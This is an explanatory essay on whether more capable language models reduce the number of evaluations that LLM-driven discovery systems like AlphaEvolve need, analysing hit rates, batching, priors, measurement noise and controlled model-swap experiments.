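# Whether stronger AI models reduce the number of evaluations automated discovery needs

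## How the search works and what counts as an evaluation

Automated discovery uses computers to propose and test candidates for new objects or methods, such as a faster algorithm, a denser packing or a better recipe for a chemical reaction. In many recent systems, the *proposer* is a large language model (a neural network that learns to write text and code from very large collections of both). An *evaluator*, which may be a short program, a laboratory experiment or the training of another model, scores each candidate, and the scores guide the proposer's next candidates. An *evaluation* is one run of the evaluator on one candidate.

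When each evaluation is slow, the number of evaluations needed limits how fast a system can improve toward its objective. If a more capable model needed a tenth as many, a laboratory that runs one test at a time could finish a year-long search in about five weeks.

### One cycle, with 26 circles

A small geometry problem shows how the search runs. The task is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A decent answer is easy to find by hand. Placing 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid, with a small one in a gap between four of them, gives a sum of about 2.541. Further gains are small and hard to get. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that their Google DeepMind system of that name raised the best known sum from 2.6340 to 2.6358, and other groups have since used the task to test their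 own systems.

The model usually writes a program that computes the circles' positions instead of writing the positions itself. *EvoAlloc* (2026) reproduces one such program. The program lays out the centres in several starting patterns (hexagonal, concentric and others), moves them for up to 35,000 steps of simulated annealing (a random search that accepts some bad moves early and fewer later), and then solves for the largest radii that fit. The evaluator runs the program, checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and returns the sum of the radii.

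Novikov and colleagues give the search cycle in six lines of pseudocode. The system first draws a parent program from a database of scored programs, along with a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt containing their code, their scores and an instruction to improve the parent. The language model returns an edit, typically a block of old code and the block that should replace it. The system applies the edit to produce a child program, runs the evaluator on it, stores it with its score, and draws again. In the circle task, an early parent might place the circles on a grid, and a child might swap the grid for a spiral or add a numerical optimiser at the end. The best program found by the open-source system in *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses both a spiral and a numerical optimiser.

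The *search method* is everything around the model in this loop, and it involves many design choices. One is how to pick the parent program. Lange and colleagues describe a rule that ranks the stored programs by score and picks the program of rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). When α is zero, every program has the same chance, and as α grows, the search picks the current best more often. Their preferred rule combines a factor that rises with the program's score and another, 1/(1 + n), that falls with the number n of children the program already has, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same programs.

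Without feedback, the search becomes *best-of-N*, which draws N independent proposals from the model, scores them all and keeps the best. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) splits a budget of C model calls into T generations of N proposals each, so that C = T × N. At T = 1 the whole budget goes into one batch of parallel proposals, which is best-of-N, and at T = C the system refines a single line of programs one step at a time. Best-of-N is a useful baseline because it depends only on the model, the prompt and the evaluator. Any gain a more elaborate system makes over it at the same budget comes from using earlier results.

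### Four quantities that papers run together

Calling a system "sample-efficient" can mean that it needs fewer model calls, fewer evaluations, less computation per evaluation or a lower total cost. One of these can fall while another stays the same or rises.

A *model call* is one request to the proposer, and it need not lead to an evaluation. If an edit is invalid, for example because it changes code that should stay fixed, ShinkaEvolve asks the model for another one. It also scores how similar each new program is to the stored ones. If the score is above 0.95, it can ask a second language model whether the program is really different, and it rejects near-duplicates before they reach the evaluator. So the 150 evaluations that Lange and colleagues report for circle packing are not 150 model calls. *EvoAlloc* adds an allocator that decides whether to evaluate each circle-packing program in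 full or discard it. Other systems get several candidates from one call. *TurboEvolve* (2026) requests a set of candidates together and compares this with a control that generates the same number one at a time in separate calls.

Evaluations also vary in size. Novikov and colleagues note that running an evaluator may take seconds on one device, or on the order of 100 compute-hours. AlphaEvolve can also stage its tests, so that a weak program fails an early test that needs little compute and never reaches the more demanding ones. Whether that program counts as one evaluation or a fraction of one is a matter of convention. In another of ShinkaEvolve's tasks, the candidate is a procedure for solving competition mathematics problems with a small language model. Each evaluation runs the procedure three times over 30 problems, with up to ten model queries per problem, for a total of as many as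 900 queries.

In AlphaEvolve's *search mode*, the language model writes a search heuristic. The evaluator runs the heuristic for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, starting from the best construction found so far, and scores it by the best construction it finds in that time. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses this mode by default for problems where the goal is a good construction, however the program finds it. A call to a language model is slow, while checking one arrangement of circles or one small graph takes almost no time, so a conventional search can try far more candidates than a model could write. One model call can lead to a search through millions of constructions.

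That usually counts as one call and one evaluation. A thousand such evaluations could cover billions of constructions, but a reader who sees only the count would not know that. The count may also depend on the time limit for each evaluation. Novikov and colleagues give 1,000 seconds as an example, while Georgiev and colleagues give 100, and a limit ten times longer might well lower the number of evaluations a search needs even if the model stays the same. Counts from two systems are comparable only if each evaluation uses roughly the same amount of computing.

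The last quantity is total cost, which is aM + bE for a search that makes M model calls at an average price a and E evaluations at an average price b. Which term is larger depends on the field. In circle packing, evaluations are close to free, so model calls make up almost all of the cost. In a chemistry laboratory, experiments make up almost all of it, so a more expensive model can pay for itself by saving even a few of them.

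In X-evolve, one model call can lead to many evaluations. The model marks certain snippets of its program as adjustable and lists alternatives for each, so three snippets with three options each give 27 different programs from one call. A separate algorithm, which doesn't use a language model, then samples and scores combinations in batches until the score stops improving. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system typically uses around 10,000 model calls, compared with roughly a million samples for FunSearch, the DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve. At the prices the paper quotes, 20,000 calls cost about 18 dollars.

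In Zhai and colleagues' ablation of X-evolve, the test problem was to find a large set of mutually unconnected points in a graph built from a 13-vertex cycle. With adjustable snippets, the search passed a high score in fewer than 11 model calls, and without them it needed more than 2,854. Most of that advantage disappears when the results are plotted against evaluations instead of model calls. The two versions with adjustable snippets reached their best average results after 261,501 and 1,372,816 evaluations. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the technique doesn't significantly reduce the number of evaluations, and that evaluation might become the new bottleneck. This hardly matters for their problems, because a model call costs far more than an evaluation. But researchers who need a furnace or a cell culture for each evaluation need to reduce evaluations, and X-evolve's hundredfold saving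 is in model calls.

The cost formula leaves out elapsed time. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. Runs with more threads beat the previous record sooner but used more model calls in total, because each thread proposes without waiting for the others' results. Different fields therefore limit different resources. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares search methods under limits on model spending for mathematical bounds, evaluations for the design of problem-solving procedures, and clock time for machine-learning competitions.

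### Two ways to measure a search, and how each misleads

*Evaluations to target* is the number of evaluations a search uses before it first reaches a stated score, as in "ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing in under 150 evaluations." The *fixed-budget score* is the best score reached within a stated number of evaluations. *TurboEvolve* reports a version of it called Mean@800, which averages each run's best score after 800 programs.

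The number of evaluations to target addresses the practical question more directly, but it depends heavily on where the target is set. Near the record in circle packing, scores differ only in the fourth decimal place or beyond, and a tiny shift in the target can add many evaluations. The 150-evaluation run used a checking script that accepted errors of up to one millionth. When Lange and colleagues repeated the search with an exact check, they needed more samples to reach nearly the same sum. The fixed-budget score, by contrast, barely changes near the ceiling, so two systems can have almost equal scores at 800 evaluations even if one of them got there after 100.

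Both measures describe a single run, and runs vary a great deal. Zhai and colleagues ran the same model three times on the 13-cycle problem, changing only the random seed, and it took 736, 1,211 and 4,199 model calls to match the best known result. Reporting only the quickest run would give 736, but the average is 2,049 and the total is 6,146. The same would apply to evaluations. Another model in the same experiment never reached the target within the cap of 10,000 calls. The results table lists 10,000 for each of its runs, so its average of 10,000 is only a lower bound on the calls it needed.

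FunSearch, the best-known case, found a record set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, with no three points in a line, in 4 of its 140 runs. Counting the evaluations in only one successful run would leave out the 136 that failed. At that rate, a researcher should expect to need about 35 runs per success.

When the budget is fixed, reporting only the best run inflates the score. The best result from 20 runs of 150 evaluations is a result at 3,000 evaluations. If a single run reaches some excellent score one time in ten, the best of 20 independent runs will reach it about 88 percent of the time, and a paper that shows only that best run makes a one-in-ten outcome look routine. (This differs from best-of-N, which keeps the best *proposal* and counts all N of them.) Xing and colleagues find that most systems of this type report only the best of an unspecified number of runs, with run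 sizes ranging from about 150 model calls to 204,800 candidates. Their own experiments use ten random seeds per setting. When they let an 8-billion-parameter model refine a single lineage of programs for 512 calls, it reliably did well on circle packing, but on two other geometry problems several runs got stuck at poor scores. A claim that the number of evaluations has fallen should therefore be supported by at least the distribution of results over all runs, including the failures.

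### What "stronger" can mean

The word "stronger" is also loosely defined. Researchers who compare a stronger proposer with a weaker one may mean that it is larger, newer, more expensive or better on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), and a model that is ahead on one of these measures isn't always ahead on the others.

Zhai and colleagues order their models by size, measured as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). This ordering is ambiguous because the largest model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion on any one call, fewer than the 72 billion of the model ranked below it. Size also affects how much computation a call takes. Xing and colleagues estimate the arithmetic operations in a call as twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) processed, so a 14-billion-parameter model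 does about eight times the work of a 1.7-billion one on the same text. They argue that counting calls is therefore an unfair way to compare how much computation different models use. The number of calls is still a fair measure of the number of evaluations if each call leads to one, and the number of evaluations is what matters when evaluation uses most of the resources.

Georgiev and colleagues use a high-performance model as the stronger one. Its price is about 15 times higher per token read and 30 times higher per token written. Price is easy to look up, but the seller sets it, and it may not closely match the model's ability.

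The effect of a newer model is the hardest to isolate, because the rest of the system usually changes too. Novikov and colleagues contrast FunSearch, which used millions of samples from small models, with AlphaEvolve, for which thousands from leading models suffice. AlphaEvolve's models were both newer and larger, but its prompts were also much richer, it could edit whole files instead of single functions, and each evaluation could run for hours on many processors, up from 20 minutes on one. The drop in samples therefore can't be attributed to the models alone.

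Many headline results come from a mix of models. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run used five models from two companies, ranging from Claude Sonnet 4 to the very small GPT-4.1 nano, and shifted its calls toward whichever had recently produced larger improvements. Its figure of 150 evaluations depends on that whole mix, as well as on the search method and a slightly loose evaluator.

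## How the hit rate sets the number of evaluations

A more capable proposer saves evaluations by raising the *hit rate*, the probability p that a single proposal succeeds. If proposals are independent, as in best-of-N, and success means reaching a fixed target, the average number of evaluations up to and including the first success is 1/p. Doubling the hit rate halves this average, for example from 100 evaluations at 1 percent to 50 at 2 percent. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to calculate the expected cost of a correct answer from a language model, which is infinite when p is zero.

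The average is a poor guide to the budget for a single search. The chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01, a search with a budget of 100 evaluations succeeds only about 63 percent of the time. For 95 percent confidence the chance of complete failure has to fall to 0.05, which gives

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

This comes to about 298 evaluations at p = 0.01 and about 148 at p = 0.02. Both numbers are roughly three times the average needed to get a hit, and the stronger proposer still needs about half as many evaluations as the weaker one.

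### Why an average hit rate misleads

The formula applies to a single problem, and it gives badly wrong results if p is an average over many problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from a range of models and counted the problems with at least one correct answer. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. If the hit rate had been 0.02 percent on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86 percent.

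*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this kind of gap using mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of small open models. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all problems, that chance falls much more slowly, because a small fraction of them have tiny hit rates and take a very large number of attempts to solve.

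A model can have a much higher average hit rate than another and still save few evaluations. Suppose the hit rate is 0.1 on an easy problem and 0.0001 on a hard one, so that solving both takes an average of 10 + 10,000 = 10,010 evaluations. A new model that doubles the hit rate on the easy problem but does no better on the hard one almost doubles the average hit rate, but it saves only 5 evaluations.

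Sometimes the gain is more even. Brown and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, and found that models from the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. Since a sideways shift on a logarithmic scale multiplies the number of attempts by a constant, the better model in a family needs a roughly constant fraction of the weaker one's attempts, whatever share of the problems is the goal. The same pattern would appear if the better model multiplied every small hit rate by the same factor.

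If the weaker model never succeeds, there is no factor by which a stronger model reduces the number of evaluations. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. A run of n failures rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only hit rates above about 3/n. So after 10,000 failures on a problem, the average number of attempts needed to solve it is probably above 3,300 and may be infinite. A chemist who stops after 50 failed experiments can't rule out a hit rate of 6 percent.

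A hit rate also depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. When Xing and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on a geometry problem about triangles, two search methods produced no valid candidates in any run of 512 calls, but a simpler method produced some.

### Several improvements in a row

Most searches reach their target through a series of improvements, and each improvement has its own hit rate. If p_k is the probability that one proposal gets past stage k, the expected total is at most

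1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_m.

*Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (Doerr and Kötzing, 2021) sets out this result, which is established in the theory of evolutionary algorithms (programs that alter candidates at random and keep the better ones). The proof assumes that the search never gives up its best candidate and that the chance of leaving stage k never drops below p_k, whatever has happened so far. It doesn't assume independent proposals, so the result is more useful here than the simple 1/p argument, because a language model's proposals aren't independent when it sees its earlier attempts.

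Three stages with hit rates of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.002 need 5, 20 and 500 evaluations, or 525 in total. A model that doubles the hit rate on the first two stages reduces the total to 512.5, a saving of about 2 percent. A model that doubles the hit rate on only the last stage reduces it to 275. A stronger model therefore saves the most evaluations when it improves the stage with the lowest hit rate, and saves few if it improves only the stages that were already easy.

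The sum is an upper limit because a search may skip stages. Doerr and Kötzing account for this by multiplying each term by v_k, the probability that the search visits stage k, so the expected total becomes the sum of v_k/p_k. In one textbook problem, the algorithm has to turn a string of random bits into all ones from left to right. It skips each stage exactly half the time, because the next bit is often already correct, so the true average is half the simple sum.

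A capable model can also save evaluations by skipping stages. If its first draft of a circle-packing program includes a good numerical optimiser, it has skipped several early stages. But in the example above, skipping the first two stages would save only 25 of the 525 evaluations. Finding a way around the last stage would save many more. If the model does this in half of its runs, the expected number of evaluations for that stage falls from 500 to 250, the same as if its hit rate had doubled.

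Measured searches slow down as they near the record. In the single-lineage circle-packing runs by Xing and colleagues, 90 percent of bootstrap samples (random redraws from the ten runs) had reached 95 percent of the best published score by call 152 and 99 percent by call 359, but fewer than 90 percent had reached 99.9 percent by the 512-call limit. Some of that slowdown may come from runs that got stuck for good, meaning that their p_k in the formula fell close to zero.

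### When the more expensive model costs less

If each of N evaluations needs one model call, the total cost of a search is N(c + e), where c is the price of a call and e the price of an evaluation. Write N_w and c_w for the weaker model, and N_s and c_s for the stronger one, which needs fewer evaluations but charges more per call. The stronger model is cheaper overall when N_s(c_s + e) is less than N_w(c_w + e), which rearranges to

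e > (N_s c_s − N_w c_w) / (N_w − N_s).

Suppose the weaker model needs 1,000 evaluations at 0.1 cent per model call, and the stronger one needs 500 at 3 cents. One controlled comparison of models measured roughly this halving. If evaluations are free, the search costs 1 dollar with the weaker model and 15 dollars with the stronger. Both searches cost 29 dollars when the price per evaluation is (1,500 − 100)/500 = 2.8 cents. At 1 dollar per evaluation, the search costs 1,001 dollars with the weaker model and 515 dollars with the stronger.

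If each evaluation costs 10 dollars, the stronger model remains less expensive overall until its price reaches about 10 dollars a call, more than 300 times its price in the example. Using half as many evaluations can save at most half of the total bill, however much each evaluation costs, unless the stronger model is also cheaper per call.

When evaluations cost almost nothing, a stronger model saves money only if its hit rate rises by a larger factor than its price. Erol and colleagues found examples of both outcomes among models released in 2024 and early 2025. Lightweight models gave the cheapest correct answers on basic quantitative tasks. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, gave the cheapest correct answers on hard mathematics, even though they cost more per token.

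Brown and colleagues compared two models on a set of real software faults. Five attempts per fault by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, at 0.72 cents each, fixed 29.6 percent of the faults, while a single attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 17 cents, fixed 26.7 percent. DeepSeek's five attempts together cost almost five times less than Claude's one. That comparison leaves out the cost of running the tests, and five attempts can need five test runs. If every attempt is tested, the two models cost the same per fixed fault when a test run costs about 4 cents, and Claude is cheaper above that price. These models are long out of date, but the same calculation works for any pair.

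### Dollars follow evaluations, days follow rounds

Laboratories often test many candidates at once, for instance on a plate with 96 small wells. Each batch is a *round*, and its results arrive before anyone chooses the next batch. Extra evaluations add to the bill, but they lengthen the wait only if they require extra rounds.

Consider a biological test that takes three days and has 96 places per batch. A search of 1,000 evaluations takes 11 batches, or 33 days, and a search of 500 takes 6 batches, or 18 days. Halving the number of evaluations therefore cuts the time by almost as large a share as the cost. But if the weaker model needed 90 evaluations and the stronger one 45, either search would fit in one batch and take three days, so the stronger model would save money but no time.

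Those figures assume that the number of evaluations stays the same however they are grouped. In a search with successive improvements it doesn't, because every candidate on a plate builds on the same earlier results. The three-stage search above needs 525 evaluations if it runs one test at a time, but at three days per test it would take more than four years. With 96 places per round, each of the two easy stages almost always takes a single round, and the rare stage takes 5.7 rounds on average. The total is about 7.7 rounds, or 23 days, and about 740 evaluations. The batches cost some 215 extra evaluations and save four years. (How best to divide a budget between more rounds and wider ones is a question about the search method.)

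Lässig and Sudholt (2012), in *General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, give an upper bound for searches of this kind. If μ candidates run in parallel and every new best result is shared at once, the expected number of rounds is at most a constant times the number of stages, plus 1/μ times the sum of 1/p_k, where p_k is the hit rate at stage k. Larger batches and higher hit rates shrink the second term but not the first. Once the batches are large enough, the search takes about one round per improvement, and a higher hit rate reduces the number of evaluations but hardly shortens the search.

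The effect already appears at ordinary batch sizes. With 96 places in a batch, a stage with a hit rate of 0.01 takes 1.6 rounds on average. Doubling the hit rate reduces that to 1.2, which saves about 28 percent of the rounds instead of 50. The effect is stronger if the batch can grow. *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) analyses schemes that enlarge the batch after a failed round. Under these schemes, a stage with hit rate p takes on average at most log₂(1/p) + 2 rounds and at most 2/p evaluations. Doubling the hit rate from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore halves the limit on evaluations but lowers the limit on rounds only from 8.6 to 7.6.

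These savings may not make up for a slower evaluator. If each round takes k times as long, the search has to use 1/k as many rounds to finish in the same time. That means half as many rounds if the evaluator is twice as slow, and 90 percent fewer if it is ten times as slow. Suppose the three-day test becomes a six-day test, and a better model cuts the search from 1,000 evaluations to 500. The search now takes 6 rounds, or 36 days, which is longer than the original 33 because the last plate is mostly empty. A search that takes 11 rounds to make 8 successive improvements can't get down to one or two rounds through better hit rates alone, because the model would also have to skip most of the stages.

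### How much a good prior saves

The hit rate, treated so far as a given number, depends on the proposer's *prior*, meaning which candidates it tends to favour before it sees any results from the current search. Researchers studied the value of priors well before language models were used as proposers. Much of that work concerns *Bayesian optimization*, a statistical method that fits a model to past results and uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next experiment.

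*πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) adds a user's prior to Bayesian optimization. The standard method scores every possible setting by how promising it looks and tests the highest-scoring one. πBO multiplies that score by π(x)^(β/n), where π(x) is the user's probability that setting x is the best one, n is the number of steps so far, and β expresses the user's confidence. As n grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the prior loses influence and the choice depends increasingly on the data.

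Tests on two image-processing networks allowed 50 training runs each. On one, πBO reached the standard method's accuracy 2.5 times sooner. On the other, it did better after 4 steps than the standard method did after 50, a 12.5-fold reduction. The priors were centred on the default settings published with the code, which came from the original developers' own tuning. Much of the reduction was therefore due to work the developers had already done. A language model whose training data included the defaults starts with a similar advantage.

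πBO can also recover from a bad prior. When Hvarfner and colleagues placed a narrow prior in the worst region of the search space, πBO was still about level with the standard method within 100 steps. They also prove that its worst-case loss at step n is at most (max π / min π)^(β/n) times that of the standard method, where π is the prior. With their setting of β = 5 for a 50-step search, and a prior that rates the best region 1,000 times as likely as the worst, this factor is 1,000 at step 5 and about 2 at step 50. The prior doesn't change the guaranteed long-run rate of convergence. It can help or hurt in the first few dozen evaluations, which may be all that a costly laboratory search can run.

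Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measure prior knowledge more exactly, using the entropy H of the initial uncertainty about which option is best. When all options are equally likely to be best, H is the logarithm of their number (*An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, 2018), so 1,024 options amount to 10 bits and 32 options to 5 bits. Thompson sampling tests each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Over T tests, its total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option is at most √(ΓHT). The factor Γ, called the information ratio, is roughly the "cost-per-bit" of learning about the best option (*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, 2017).

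Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per test of at most √(ΓH/T). Guaranteeing an average of at most ε therefore takes T = ΓH/ε² tests, a number proportional to H. A prior that narrows 1,024 candidates to 32 halves this number, provided that Γ stays the same. Under blind guessing, the same prior would raise the hit rate from 1/1,024 to 1/32 and cut the number of tests by a factor of 32. The prior saves far less in a search that learns from its results because one test can eliminate many candidates, so a few tests would have done much of the same narrowing. This suggests that good prior knowledge helps most where each result reveals little about the other candidates.

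Both πBO's long-run guarantee and Russo and Van Roy's limit are upper bounds, so actual searches may do better. Russo and Van Roy also average over the prior, which assumes that the prior is well calibrated. Their result may therefore not hold when the proposer is confidently wrong.

### What only evaluations can supply

A prior can't contain facts that are absent from both the training data and the prompt. Suppose that exactly one of 16 catalysts works with a laboratory's own batch of starting material, because of an impurity that nobody has recorded, and that nothing published helps to identify that catalyst. Any proposer that avoids repeats, however capable, will need 8.5 tests on average to find it. A weak model might need more because it suggests the same catalyst twice. A capable model could need fewer if somebody measured the impurity and put the result in the prompt, but that measurement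 is itself an experiment.

A pass/fail test provides at most one bit of information, and it provides a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities therefore takes at least 10 such tests on average, even if each test halves the remaining possibilities. A test provides much less information when success is rare, averaging about 0.08 bits at a hit rate of 0.01 and 0.14 bits at 0.02. A model that proposes better candidates therefore also learns more from each evaluation while successes are rare. An evaluator that returns a detailed score or an error message can provide more than one bit, which is a reason to improve the evaluator's output as well as the model.

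Measurement noise sets a separate minimum. To compare a new treatment with a control, an experimenter needs enough repeated measurements to tell a real difference from chance. For a difference of d standard deviations, the usual approximation for the number per group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With d = 0.5 this gives 63 per group, or 126 measurements for one candidate. The formula has no term for who proposed the candidate. If a brilliant model names the right compound at the first attempt, confirming it still takes 126 measurements, and at that point a better prior has no more candidates to eliminate.

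A stronger proposer can lower the number of measurements needed per group only by finding candidates with larger effects. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size d, and an effect of one standard deviation needs only 16 measurements per group.

A higher hit rate can also reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidates at this standard, and 1 percent of them work. About 8 of the 10 good candidates will pass. So will about 25 of the 990 useless ones, because 5 percent of them give false alarms and half of those point in the favourable direction. If the laboratory instead tests 500 candidates of which 2 percent work, the same 8 good ones pass, but only about 12 useless ones do. It then has about 20 apparent successes to recheck instead of 33.

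## What happens when only the model is changed

The arithmetic does not show how much a stronger model raises the hit rate. The cleanest way to measure this is to swap the model while keeping the prompts, search method and evaluator the same. Reported savings from such tests range from half the evaluations to none, and in a few settings the supposedly stronger model needed more evaluations.

### Half the calls on one mathematics problem

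Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation inequality, 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with a more expensive one. In one standard version of this problem, a non-negative function with a fixed total area slides across its own mirror image, and the aim is to keep the largest overlap as small as possible. Each candidate can be evaluated quickly. Runs with the cheap model needed about twice as many model calls as those with the expensive one.

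In this set-up, the number of model calls is a good proxy for the number of evaluations. Each call produces a program that searches for a good function, and the evaluator runs every program for the same fixed time, so the evaluator's total processor time is proportional to the number of calls.

The stronger model was still the worse buy. It cost 15 times as much per token read and 30 times as much per token written, so half as many calls of similar length would cost between 7 and 15 times as much. The least expensive way to beat the published bound was to run the cheapest model many times, for a few dollars in total. Runs that used only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. But evaluations on this problem cost almost nothing. By the break-even formula in the previous section, a more expensive evaluator would narrow the difference in total cost and could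 make the stronger model the cheaper choice.

The factor of two is a rough estimate. Suppose the standard deviation of the number of calls per run is about as large as the mean, as it is for the waiting time for a single rare event. A ratio of 2 measured on 50 and 20 runs would then have a 95 percent range of about 1.2 to 3.4. Searches that advance in several steps vary less, so the real range is probably narrower. Some saving on this problem is likely to be real, but it is only one problem, and Georgiev and colleagues call it simple.

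They add that the ratio tends to be larger on harder problems. Their example is the search for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry such that every point of the geometry lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The cheap model couldn't produce the most elaborate constructions, so those have no ratio. A larger ratio on harder problems fits the sum over stages, since an easy problem may have no stage with a very low hit rate. However, the remark about harder problems is only a clause beside the main comparison, so it deserves less weight than the twofold figure.

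### Why FunSearch did well with a weaker model

Two years earlier, another DeepMind team had reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) that its results were "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM", as long as the model had trained on enough code. The team ran FunSearch with Codey, a code-writing model built on Google's PaLM 2 family. They chose a fast model over a slower one of higher quality and drew about a million samples. A table that Novikov and colleagues compiled, and that Georgiev and colleagues reprint, lists "no benefit from larger" models for FunSearch and a benefit from state-of-the-art models for AlphaEvolve.

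These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different quantities. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report results after a very large number of samples, which is close to a fixed-budget score. If one model finds a record construction once in 100,000 tries and another once in 50,000, both will almost certainly find it within a million tries. Their final results will look the same, even though the second model needs half as many evaluations on average.

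AlphaEvolve also leaves more of the work to the model than FunSearch does. In FunSearch, a human writes the skeleton of the program and the model fills in one function of up to 10 or 20 lines, after seeing two earlier versions of it. AlphaEvolve lets the model rewrite the whole algorithm, so a model that knows more numerical methods has more chances to use them. This is a plausible explanation, but the other differences between the two systems make it hard to test.

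FunSearch's designers also had little reason to limit the number of evaluations. A typical experiment used 15 processes to draw samples from the model and 150 to run evaluations on ordinary, inexpensive processors, so it was sensible to choose a fast model that produced more candidates per hour. Generating candidates faster would not help a laboratory that can test only ten a week.

### Model size, at equal calls and at equal computation

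Xing and colleagues varied model size more systematically. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and four models from the open Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first was packing 26 circles. In the second, the distance problem, the program places 16 points in the plane so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair. In the third, it places 11 points in an equilateral triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. They ran each setting ten times, and scores are fractions of the best published result.

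Among the smaller models, size clearly helped. With 128 calls, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised the best average score from 0.62 to 0.79 on circle packing and from 0.75 to 0.91 on the distance problem.

The step from 8 to 14 billion parameters gave less clear results. With 512 calls, the larger model did better on the distance problem (0.981 against 0.960) but worse on circle packing (0.980 against 0.999). In best-of-N, the smaller model did better on both the distance problem (0.944 against 0.867) and circle packing (0.989 against 0.926). The larger model's lead on the distance problem therefore came from how it used earlier results, since its proposals without them were no better.

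Xing and colleagues also record how many calls it took for 90 percent of resampled runs to reach a given score. The table below compares the two larger Qwen3 models under three search methods. The greedy method always edits the best program so far, while ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve) keep a more varied population of programs.

| Task and target score | Search method | Calls, 8 billion parameters | Calls, 14 billion parameters |
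|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 0.95 | Greedy | 152 | 186 |
| Circle packing, 0.99 | Greedy | 359 | not reached |
| Circle packing, 0.95 | ShinkaEvolve | 45 | 39 |
| Circle packing, 0.99 | ShinkaEvolve | 73 | 146 |
| Distance, 0.80 | Greedy | 212 | 257 |
| Distance, 0.95 | Greedy | 485 | 418 |
| Distance, 0.80 | ShinkaEvolve | 71 | 34 |
| Distance, 0.95 | ShinkaEvolve | not reached | 210 |
| Distance, 0.80 | OpenEvolve | 119 | 80 |
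| Distance, 0.95 | OpenEvolve | not reached | 259 |

On the distance problem with ShinkaEvolve, the larger model needed about half as many calls as the smaller one to reach 0.80, a saving similar to the one Georgiev and colleagues measured. Only the larger model reached the higher target. On circle packing with the same method, the larger model needed twice as many calls to reach 0.99. Testing only one of these tasks could therefore have suggested either that a larger model saves calls or that it needs more, depending on the task chosen.

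The programs from the greedy runs help explain why. On circle packing, the 8-billion model wrote two kinds of program. One kind used a hand-coded layout of circles in rows and never scored above about 0.89. The other passed such a layout to a numerical optimiser from SciPy, a standard software library, and reached about 1.0. Every run that finished above 0.99 had switched to the optimiser. One run switched at the 13th call and another at the 438th, with the same model and settings. The number of evaluations needed to get near the record therefore depends mostly on how soon the model proposes using the optimiser, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often it does so. ShinkaEvolve's prompt for this task explicitly suggests the optimiser, which may be why both models reached 0.95 within 45 calls there.

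The same tool hurt results on the distance problem. A simple formula that puts 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one scores 0.96. Six of the ten runs settled instead on programs that used a SciPy optimiser, and all six scored lower. A tendency to try a numerical optimiser early would save evaluations on the first task but waste them on the second.

Xing and colleagues' main result about model size is that most of the larger models' lead disappeared when scores were plotted against arithmetic operations instead of calls. The curves for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models nearly coincided on the distance problem, as did those for the two larger models on circle packing until they approached the ceiling. A smaller model that makes more calls can therefore often match a larger one for the same amount of computation.

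That matters mainly when running the model, rather than the evaluator, is the largest expense. Suppose a 4-billion-parameter model needs 350 calls to match what a 14-billion-parameter model does in 100, and both use the same total computation. In circle packing, the two are equally good choices. But if each call leads to a chemical experiment that costs $50, the smaller model's search costs $17,500 in experiments and the larger one's costs $5,000. The chemist therefore needs a comparison at equal numbers of calls. Larger models often do better on that comparison, though the table shows that the lead is unreliable between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

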